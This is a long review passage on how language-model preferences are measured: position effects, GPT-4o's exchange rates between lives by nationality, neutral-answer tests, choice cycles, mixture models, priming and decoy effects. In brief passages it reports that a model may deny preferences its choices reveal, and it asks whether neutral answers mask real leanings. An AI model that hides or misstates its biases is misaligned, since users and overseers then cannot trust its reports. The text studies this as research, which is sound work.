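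Some results fit the indifference account. Li included paragraphs of made-up words, which give a model little reason to prefer one over another. Estimated error rates were between 20% and 50% for these and for paragraphs of random English words, but below 20% for nearly all the meaningful texts. The share of conflicting answers rose with the error rate. But a constant bias would also decide more comparisons when the options are close. The Llama result is harder to explain by indifference alone. Llama's consistent choices were about equally one-sided for its own descriptions and for other models' descriptions, yet position decided nearly three times as many of the choices about its own descriptions.

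Position does not overwhelm GPT-4o's preferences on the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, contrary to the broad version of the critics' claim. The conference version of their paper reports an average confidence of 90.3%, where confidence is the share of answers, over both orders, that went to the more popular option. A pair that position decides completely has a confidence of 50%, so at most 19% of pairs could be of this kind, even if every other pair had a confidence of 100%. However, many of these outcomes were very different from each other, and position matters more when the options are similar.

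When a model always chooses A, whichever item is listed there, the result is best interpreted as a preference too weak to outweigh the effect of position under that prompt. Counting such a pair as a tie does little harm to the overall ranking of a varied list, but it does more harm when the finding concerns small differences between similar entities.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

The best-known result from forced choices is GPT-4o's exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived it by fitting a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to each country's scores, where N is the number of lives saved.

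If the United States and Japan have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

N(US) / N(Japan) = exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a)

With a slope of 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of ten. In Mazeika and colleagues' chart of eleven countries, Nigeria came first and the United States last. By the same method, about ten Christian lives had the same value as one atheist life. The researchers call such results "morally concerning biases" and point out that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

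Under this formula, the exchange rate can be high either because the model leans strongly towards one country or because it responds weakly to the number of lives. A gap of 0.5 in b gives a rate of 1.6 if the slope is 1, but a rate of 12 if the slope is 0.2. With the lower slope, the model leans only mildly towards one country and hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten. A reader can't tell from the exchange rate alone which explanation applies.

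A position effect influences these rates less than the scores. Averaging over both orders leaves two equal options at 50%, and if it shrinks the gap in b and the slope by the same factor, the rate stays the same. The wording of the outcomes matters more. The experiment didn't tell GPT-4o that the people in the other option would die. When one critic added this to the prompt and reran the experiment, the model's rates moved much closer to one, although Nigeria still ranked above Japan and Japan above the United States.

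### The test with a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy of countries depended on the forced choice. They used the same eleven countries and the same model, GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1. Each question offered two options, saving the life of a person from one country or from another. In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B", with "No preference" in the middle. The other version left out the midpoint, so each of the four remaining answers favoured one of the two countries. They asked about every pair three times in each order, for a total of 330 questions per version.

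On the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, as in the earlier study. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "No preference" every time, so all eleven countries scored 0.5. Khan and colleagues conclude that answers of this kind are largely produced by the question's format and don't reveal stable internal preferences.

A general tendency to pick the middle of a scale is unlikely to explain the model's neutral answers. In another of their experiments, models compared cover letters on a five-point scale that also had "No preference" in the middle, and the ratings were widely spread. A more direct check would be to ask GPT-4o on the same scale whether it prefers to save one person or a thousand from the same country. If it answered "No preference", its neutral answers about countries would mean little.

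Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers and calculated exchange rates. A model that values all lives equally could use nationality only to break an exact tie. It would then show a hierarchy on the four-point scale and none on the five-point scale, but it would still choose two Americans over one Japanese person. A model that truly valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would choose the Japanese person. The neutral answers are therefore good evidence against reading the four-point hierarchy as a considered view about whose life matters more, but they do not test the exchange rates for unequal numbers.

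Both results can follow from a single set of probabilities. Suppose the model gives the neutral answer a probability of 99.9% when it is available, one country 0.09% and the other 0.01%. It will most likely answer "No preference" 330 times out of 330. Without the neutral answer, the model picks the favoured country 90% of the time if the odds between the countries stay the same, though changing the prompt can change those odds. A forced win rate of 90% therefore doesn't measure how much a preference affects the model's answers when it is free to decline.

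The same caution applies to charities and other entities. Slama and colleagues pressed for a choice more firmly than a plain A/B question does. In their prompt, they acknowledged that preferences can be subjective and asked for "a reasonable selection anyway". For models from one provider, they also wrote the opening of the model's answer, and they told models from the other provider to begin with a statement of compliance. They did this because an earlier version had produced many refusals. Their scores show which entity a model names under these conditions, and some of the wins could be tie-breaks.

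A statistical model can allow for some of this. Chawla and colleagues note that language models sometimes say they are choosing at random, and add a term for it:

P(i beats j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Here α is the chance that the model effectively chooses at random. If α is 0.4, even an entity with a far higher score wins only 80% of the time. The term accounts for random choices, but not for ties that a model always breaks with the same slight leaning. Only a prompt that allows a neutral answer can reveal those ties. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in questions about values, many models chose them often.

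### Could a neutral answer hide a real leaning?

Developers train models to avoid ranking people by nationality, so GPT-4o may have learned to answer "No preference" regardless of which option it would otherwise choose. If so, the forced choice is the better measure because it removes that answer. The test by Khan and colleagues can't rule this out, since their results fit both a model trained not to state its preference and a model that has no preference and only breaks ties.

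Unequal numbers would help to separate the possibilities. A researcher could ask a model to choose between saving one person from Japan and saving five people from the United States, with "No preference" as a third option. A model that values lives equally should save the five. A model that really values one life from Japan as much as ten from the United States should save the one, even though it could answer "No preference". Choosing "No preference" would suggest that the model has learned to refuse to compare nationalities, because a model that valued lives equally wouldn't be indifferent between one life and five. The researcher should also ask about one and five people from the same country, to check that the model responds to numbers at all.

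The probabilities behind the neutral answers would provide further evidence. If the small probability left for the other answers consistently favours the same countries in both orders and under different wordings, the model has a leaning that its visible answers don't show. To learn whether the leaning has consequences, a researcher would have to use tasks that mention only one nationality at a time, such as advice on how much to spend on a rescue, because these give the model no comparison to decline. If the advice were the same for every country, the leaning would have little practical importance.

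Later work has repeated parts of the exchange-rate study on models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method to compare how models value lives by race and sex. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing all the groups equally. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, saving 60 people from Kenya, Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the highest-scoring outcomes for countries, which resembles the earlier pattern. The pattern for religion looks different, since saving 1,000 Christians was at or near the top.

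These repetitions show that models other than GPT-4o also produce unequal scores, but they use the original method of fitting scores to choices between outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the ranking of countries also changes with the model's deployment setting. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of four-point and five-point scales on a newer model, so it is unknown whether current models would also answer "No preference" every time.

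## Do a model's choices contradict one another?

A model contradicts itself if it picks Clearwell Trust over Harbour Meals, Harbour Meals over Lantern Fund, and Lantern Fund over Clearwell Trust. No order of the three charities agrees with all three choices. Such a *cycle* is a problem for anyone who publishes scores, because a scoring method puts the entities in a single order even when no order fits all the choices.

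### Counting cycles

The three pairwise choices among three entities have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle in 25% of triples, the baseline for judging any cycle rate.

A researcher can count the cycles in a long list without checking every triple. In a triple with no cycle, exactly one entity beats both of the others. An entity that beats s others plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of triples without a cycle, so for n entities

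cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

If the three charities in the example each beat Second Kennel as well, the win totals are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Summing w(w − 1)/2 over these totals, where w is a charity's number of wins, gives 3. Four charities make four triples, so there is 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to calculate Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible for a list of that length. With 72 entities there are 59,640 triples, of which at most 15,540 can be cycles. Random choices would give about 14,910 cycles and a coefficient of 0.04, so a score near zero means the choices are about as inconsistent as coin flips.

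The result also depends on whether a researcher counts single answers or majority choices. In the earlier example with charities A, B and C, the model picked A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 90%. The majority choices contain no cycle. But if a researcher takes one random answer per pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 10%. Randomness alone can produce cycles like these, but not a cycle among well-measured majority choices.

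### What a ranking hides

A single direct ranking can't contain a cycle. If it puts Clearwell above Harbour and Harbour above Lantern, it also puts Clearwell above Lantern. A set of ratings can't contain a cycle either, because numbers have an order. A model with contradictory paired choices can therefore still produce a ranking that looks consistent, and the researcher sees the inconsistency only by asking again and getting a different ranking.

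Suppose a model ranks three entities in three fresh sessions and gives A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority results form a cycle, a paradox that Condorcet described for elections in 1785. All three entities have a median rank of 2, so a study that reported median ranks would show a tie.

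Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method that shuffled the list at random and answered every pair according to the shuffled order would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless. A low cycle rate within one run therefore doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same order. They tested for cycles and for changes between runs on two tasks, deciding which homeless households should get help first and which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Of three models, Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A preference study needs both checks for paired comparisons, but only the comparison between runs is informative for direct rankings.

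### Few cycles among varied outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose among 500 outcomes and measured how often random triples of outcomes formed a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The rate fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices.

The variety of the outcomes made a low rate of cycles easier to reach, just as it made the choices easier to predict. If the win rates in a triple are 99%, 99% and 99.9%, even one randomly sampled answer per pair produces a cycle only about 0.1% of the time. If the rate over all triples is 1%, it could still be much higher among similar outcomes. The 500 outcomes make 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles.

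A model acting as a judge may contradict itself more often when the options are similar in quality. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare responses that three chatbots gave to the same instruction. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions whether or not the chatbots were similar, which is close to the rate random choice would produce.

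Much of this inconsistency came from the order in which the responses were shown. Swapping them changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's winner in at least one comparison on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on instructions where swapping never changed the winner. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applied different criteria to different pairs. A model could do the same with charities by comparing two on cost and another two on the urgency of the need.

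Step-by-step reasoning, a common remedy, reduced the effect of position but increased the number of cycles. Letting the judge declare a tie, another common remedy, increased both. A checklist of criteria reduced cycles slightly. Both judges date from 2023, so these effects may differ in current models, but newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It excludes some triples as untestable, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 25% baseline.

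When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all instructions, the cycles among the 20 chatbots disappeared. Averaging over many questions can thus produce a consistent order from judgments that contradict one another on individual questions.

### A stricter rule than "no cycles"

A model's choices can be inconsistent with a single scale even if they don't form a cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If all three lie on one scale and every comparison is equally noisy, A is at least as far from C as B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, defines it and two weaker rules.

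| Rule | Lowest permitted rate for A over C | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The larger of the other two rates | 80% |
| Moderate | The smaller of the other two rates | 70% |
| Weak | One half | 50% |

Only a violation of the weak rule is a majority cycle. If the model chose A over C 75% of the time, that would break the strong rule, but a count of cycles would not include it.

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong rule on seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Their four tasks, on jokes, car dilemmas, city populations and half-lives, had 50 items each. For every triple, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of what the strong rule requires, counting zero if it didn't, and then averaged the shortfalls.

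Random variation alone produces some shortfalls, so the researchers estimated how many to expect. They fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average shares of wins into a win rate, requiring only that the curve never falls. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers that obeyed the strong rule apart from sampling noise. For nearly every model and task, the real answers had larger shortfalls than the simulated ones.

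In one example, GPT-OSS 20B's majority choices form a true cycle, which no single ordering can produce. When asked whom the car should sacrifice, it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of four wordings and two option orders. The shortfall was larger than expected in all eight conditions for every model and task, but the size of the excess varied greatly. The median over the eight conditions was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess of 0.02 points is statistically detectable because there are so many answers, but it would hardly affect any ranking. For six of the seven models, the excess was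 largest on the car dilemmas.

### How one ordering can break the strong rule

The strong rule follows from a single ordering only if the noise has the same distribution for every entity. Chawla and colleagues state this condition, but they also say that all Thurstone models obey the rule, which is true only when the entities have equal standard deviations. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation.

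Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 5, 0.3 and 0.3. Thurstone's formula gives these win rates:

| Pair | Gap between means | Combined spread | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 5.01 | 57.9% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.42 | 99.1% |
| A over C | 2 | 5.01 | 65.5% |

The strong rule requires A to beat C at least 99.1% of the time, so these rates break it by more than 33 percentage points. The means still put the entities in a clear order, and each entity wins more than half of its comparisons with those below it. The violation occurs because A's value varies so much that it often falls below both of the others. A model's choices might show this pattern for a charity it associates with both great successes and serious scandals.

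A Thurstone model with independent draws can't produce a majority cycle, whatever the spreads, because an entity wins more than half the time only if its mean is higher, and means can't form a cycle. The model also always satisfies the moderate rule. If A has a higher mean than B, and B a higher mean than C, the gap between the means of A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. The combined spread of A and C is never more than the sum of the other two combined spreads. The ratio of gap to combined spread, which determines the win rate, is therefore at least as large for A and C as the smaller of the other two ratios.

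Both studies' findings can therefore be true. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among very different outcomes, and their largest models were far bigger than the seven that Chawla and colleagues tested. Chawla and colleagues used items similar to one another and a rule that choices can break without forming a cycle. Unequal spreads could account for some of their violations but not for cycles such as the one with the athlete, and their average shortfall combines both kinds. Counting violations of the moderate rule separately would show how much of the inconsistency a Thurstone model with unequal spreads can't explain.

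### Cycles created by option order

Keeping the option order fixed prevents a researcher from mixing answers given under different conditions, but it also leaves the position effect in the data. That effect can create cycles even if the model has a single preference ordering.

Suppose three charities, Lantern, Harbour and Clearwell, have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the position effect γ adds 1.5 to the score of whichever is listed first. If the prompts always list Lantern before the other two and Harbour before Clearwell, then Lantern beats Harbour, Harbour beats Clearwell, and Clearwell beats Lantern, each 62% of the time. These choices form a cycle, even though the underlying scores rank Clearwell first, Harbour second and Lantern third. Averaging over both option orders removes the cycle. Clearwell then beats Harbour 65% of the time, Harbour beats Lantern 65%, and Clearwell beats Lantern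 80%.

In the fixed-order tests by Chawla and colleagues, one item of each pair always came first, so a position effect could have produced some of the violations. Their main test combines both orders, so a constant position effect can't cause violations there. But it also combines four wordings, and the model may rank the items differently under each. These different rankings, together with a constant position effect, could therefore explain both results. Averaging the two orders separately for each wording would test this.

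The same problem affects *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models. The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. The seven principles included fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. Each model judged six sets of stories of differing severity, with the options in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the models.

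In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single order of the principles. Random choices among seven items would do so only 0.24% of the time. But the position of the options can create consistent orders as well as cycles. A model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect order in both versions, and one would be the reverse of the other. Grok came close to this on one set of stories, where physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious when the options were swapped. Across all five models, swapping the options changed the order of the principles, or the violations of that order, in 26 of 30 cases.

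After the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single order. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order matched none of the orders from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created an order that wasn't there. That is a fair criticism of averaging over different stories, but averaging over option orders removes an effect unrelated to the principles. Their combined analysis doesn't separate these two kinds of averaging. Averaging only the two option orders for each set of stories would show how much of the inconsistency remains.

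### The mixture model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several orderings and that each answer follows one of them. The model learned from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and developers then trained it on ratings from people who also disagreed. Each ordering may be consistent, but the combined answers can form cycles, as the three rankings from separate sessions did.

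Their mixture Bradley-Terry model gives each entity a separate score in every ordering:

P(i beats j) = Σk πk [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + exp(−(θik − θjk)))]

Here πk is the share of answers that follow ordering k, θik is the score of entity i in that ordering, and αk is the chance of a random choice, as in the formula for a single ordering. Random choices move win rates towards 50% but can't break the strong rule by themselves, so any violations that the model reproduces must come from combining different orderings.

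To summarize the fit, they calculate an effective number of orderings:

effective number = exp(−Σk πk ln πk)

Two orderings with equal shares of the answers give an effective number of 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the effective number is 1.38. The fit allowed at most five orderings, so the highest possible effective number is 5.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
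|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64† | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49† | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97† |

The four results marked † come from fits that converged poorly, meaning the sampling procedure had not settled on a reliable answer. Two of them are among the five joke results above 1. The results close to 5 are also uncertain. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known orderings, it worked well for up to four orderings but less well for five. A value near 5, the limit, could also mean that more than five orderings were needed.

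They then left out some pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing win rates. The mixture did as well as or better than a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. On city populations, the gain was small or absent, even though the fits for four language models had between 2.18 and 4.86 effective orderings. The single-ordering models were Bradley-Terry models with and without the random-choice term. A Thurstone model with unequal spreads would have been a stronger baseline, because it can also violate the strong rule. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

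The mixture also doesn't explain all the violations. OLMo 3 7B had a median excess shortfall of 7.7 percentage points on half-lives, one of the largest in the study, but the fit found a single ordering. Gemma 3 12B had an excess of 4.1 points on the same task, and the fit again found a single ordering. A single Bradley-Terry ordering can't break the strong rule, so these violations must have another cause, such as the position effect left in the fixed-order tests.

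### Several value systems or patchy knowledge?

The car dilemmas provide the strongest evidence for reading the orderings as value systems. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to people's votes and found two orderings that made moral sense. One, with 59% of the votes, protected children and pregnant women. The other, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the more common human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68. But the orderings of Gemma 3 12B matched neither human pattern. One of them is hard to describe as a value system, because it spared pregnant women but sacrificed children in strollers.

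Ranking cities by population is a useful check because it involves no values. If multiple orderings reflected multiple value systems, a model should have only one ordering for this task. Four of the seven models had more than two. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, 41st in its main ordering but third, nearly level with New York, in orderings that accounted for 41% of its answers. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent mistakes about particular items "structured confusion".

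When a model orders charities in several different ways, the cause may therefore be ignorance about the charities rather than different values. The model may treat Clearwell Trust as a large, proven organisation in some answers and as a small, unknown one in others. That would produce two orderings even if the model always applied the same standard. A researcher could test this by adding a short factual description of each charity to the prompt. If the model then gave only one ordering, the disagreement was mostly about facts. If it still gave two, and they differed in a way that made sense, such as one favouring charities that help people and the other favouring charities that help animals, different values would be the better explanation.

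Repeated direct rankings can help distinguish two distinct orderings from noisy scores, because each ranking of 36 charities shows a whole order at once. With paired comparisons, the mixture model has to infer which ordering produced each answer. Across 100 fresh sessions, a model's rankings should fall into two groups if it has two distinct orderings, or vary around a single order if its scores are merely noisy.

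### Can any mixture of orders fit?

Researchers can also test whether any mixture of orders at all could produce a set of win rates. An order that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C, so every mixture of orders satisfies

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) note that neither this condition nor the weak rule implies the other. Win rates of 90%, 90% and 60% contain no cycle but break the condition, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2. The rates from Condorcet's three rankings, 67%, 67% and 33%, form a cycle but satisfy the condition.

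Thurstone models satisfy the condition even with unequal spreads, because drawing a value for every entity puts all the entities in order. Bradley-Terry and the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues also satisfy it. If a set of choices fails the condition, none of these models can fully describe that set. Win rates calculated from repeated direct rankings always satisfy the condition because they come from a mixture of orders, so only paired comparisons can reveal this kind of inconsistency.

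Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 choices between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of winning $4.75. They tested the weak rule and the mixture condition on five sets of gambles in six formats, a total of 600 tests. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, all in versions trained for conversation. But Song and colleagues combined the results from the two option orders, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would have given every gamble a 50% win rate and passed. Any three win rates between one third and two thirds satisfy the mixture condition.

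Wasson and colleagues' study of moral principles kept the options' presentation orders separate, and only 13 of 60 sets fitted a mixture of preference orders. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each passed in five of 12 sets, while Gemini and Llama 4 passed in none. Gemini did pass when its results were averaged over all its sets. These results are evidence against the idea that each answer follows one of several consistent preference orders. However, a strong position effect could also cause the failures, so they don't rule out a mixture of preference orders combined with a preference for one position.

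### Contradictions in dollar amounts

A model's choices can imply a consistent order of the options but inconsistent distances between them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this using willingness to pay. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, but the same test would work for a model's own.

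One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Another showed two offers with prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make them equally attractive. Suppose a model says that a traveller would pay up to $300 for flight X, which costs $220, and up to $480 for flight Y, which costs $360. The traveller gains $80 from X and $120 from Y, so a consistent model asked to compare the two directly should say that Y's price would have to rise by about $40 to make the offers equally attractive.

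The differences in value found by direct comparisons should also add up. If Y is worth $40 more than X after allowing for price, and Z is worth $25 more than Y, then Z should be worth $65 more than X. If comparing Z directly with X gave $30 instead, that result would contradict the other two without creating a cycle, because Z would still rank above X.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and checked whether the average answers differed by more than chance. They also counted reversals, where the two calculations clearly favoured different offers.

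| Model | Comparisons that don't add up | Of which reversals | Item prices that conflict with comparisons | Of which reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 of 96 | 4 | 41 of 48 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 of 96 | 1 | 37 of 48 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 96 | 0 | 40 of 48 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 of 96 | 0 | 31 of 48 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 of 96 | 2 | 42 of 48 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 of 96 | 0 | 20 of 48 | 1 |

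For every model, conflicts between the two kinds of question were more common than conflicts among the comparisons. Some conflicts were small, because a model whose answers hardly vary can fail the test over a few dollars. Even with the best-fitting value for each item, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

Reversals were rare, so an order based on these answers would mostly stay the same if the format changed. The distances between items are less reliable, which is a bigger problem for results that depend on them, such as exchange rates between lives. A researcher who combines ratings and paired comparisons into one set of scores should first check that they agree on distances as well as order.

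## Do preferences hold in a fresh session and in another context?

Suppose a language model picks Clearwell Trust over Harbour Meals in one set of tests. That preference could be stable in three ways: when the same question is asked in a new session, when the prompt contains unrelated text or slightly different wording, and when the prompt sets a different role, persona or purpose. The evidence for stability is strong for new sessions and fairly good for unrelated text, but changing the purpose or persona often changes the answers.

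### The same question in a new session

Unless the provider has updated the model, the same prompt gives each answer the same probability in a new session, so two measurements differ only through random sampling. Slama and colleagues collected 355 answers about each entity, five against each of 71 others, so the standard error of its win rate is below 2.7 percentage points. If win rates have a standard deviation of 25 points across entities, two complete runs should correlate at about 0.99.

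Repeatability is easy to achieve with enough answers, but it doesn't show that the results will hold under other prompts. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of personality questionnaires, language models' scores were reproducible over five independent trials under neutral conditions. The scores shifted when the prompt placed the models in a particular location or described an event, and the size of the shift depended on the model.

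### How an earlier answer primes a later one

Fresh sessions matter most when a researcher wants to know whether preferences predict behaviour. A model might rank charities at random and then stick to its ranking for the rest of the conversation. If the researcher asked for donation advice in the same conversation, the advice would agree perfectly with the ranking, but in a separate session the two would be unrelated. The agreement within the conversation shows only that the model is consistent with text it has already written, not that it had an attitude towards the charities before ranking them.

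*Alignment Revisited* recommends a new chat for every prompt because a model often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Earlier turns affect ordinary answers too. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), 44.7% of answers differed materially when the model saw the whole conversation instead of only the final message. Most of that context was presumably relevant, and the answers were better with it, so the figure measures how much models use a conversation rather than how often it misleads them.

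Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested priming directly. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about a specific behaviour, such as how carefully the model intended to play a card game, and then a task that measured that behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. They did not tell the models to be consistent. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to get about 54 observations for each model and task, and correlated the questionnaire answers with the behaviour.

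| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Correlation of the behaviour with itself across the two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, which here meant going along with a group, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour vanished when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The answers were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two designs, but the behaviour changed. With the questionnaire in the conversation, the models had apparently adopted the policy they were evaluating. For honesty, most of the link survived. For implicit bias, the link was negative in both designs, so models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes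 produced more of them.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Over all tasks, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen 235B but only from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Assigning the models characters made their questionnaire answers more stable but did not restore the correlation with behaviour, which reached only 0.09 for sycophancy in separate sessions and dropped to 0.38 for honesty.

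Kocielnik and colleagues correlated answers across settings of the same model, whereas a preference study correlates scores across entities, so the size of the priming effect may differ. But their results show that priming can account for an entire correlation, a risk that Slama and colleagues avoided by using separate queries. The primed answer is still the relevant one for a user who asks for a ranking and then for advice in the same chat.

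### Separate calls and a single list

When a researcher sends each paired comparison as a separate call, the answers cannot influence one another. If the model favours Clearwell Trust unusually strongly in one comparison, that will not affect the next, as it could if all the pairs were in one conversation.

In a direct ranking, the model places each name with the whole list and its ranking so far in context. If it starts with three health charities, it may be more likely to continue with a fourth. Only repeated rankings in fresh sessions are independent of one another.

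According to *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), ranking a list in one go is particularly effective in recommender systems because the model can weigh all the candidates together. But this also makes an entity's rank depend on which other entities are on the list.

### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule under which an entity's company would not matter. Each option i has a fixed score θi, and the chance of choosing A from a set S is

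P(A | S) = e^θA / Σ e^θj

where the sum runs over every option j in S. For two options in the same set, the sums cancel:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = e^(θA − θB)

No other option appears in this ratio, so adding or removing one leaves the odds between A and B unchanged. This property is called *independence from irrelevant alternatives*. *Prism-1* (2026) notes that Luce's rule underlies both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, so scores from either may not apply to a new list of options if the property doesn't hold.

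The odds between two options can change for sensible reasons when a third is added. Suppose a model picks Harbour Meals, a charity for people, and Second Kennel, a dog charity, equally often, and a researcher adds Third Kennel, a nearly identical dog charity. Under Luce's rule, the model would pick each of the three a third of the time. If it first decides between people and dogs, it would instead pick Harbour Meals half the time and each kennel a quarter of the time, so the odds of Harbour Meals over Second Kennel would rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

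A *decoy effect* is harder to justify. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment and adapts it for language models. People choose between two comparable products, then choose again after the experimenter adds a third that is worse than one of them but not the other. Adding this decoy makes the product that beats it more popular, even if nobody wants the decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) extends this line of work to job candidates. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that Bösch (2025) found that decoys systematically influence which products agents choose in graphical interfaces.

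*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models on investment portfolios. It offered two portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and higher risk than either. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between the original two, the index of independence is

I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

An index of 1 means that the odds did not change. Independence held least well of the economic axioms overall, with average scores from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, an index of 0.122 would mean that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and an index of 0.920 would mean a factor of about 1.2. The order of the portfolios mostly stayed the same, because even a large change in the odds reverses a choice only if the model was close to indifferent.

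Part of the range may come from how sensitive each model is in general. Gemma 4's log-odds changed nearly 40 times as much as Llama's for the same difference in a portfolio's value, so a distraction of equal economic size would lower Gemma's index far more. This can't explain the whole range, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also responded strongly but scored 0.802.

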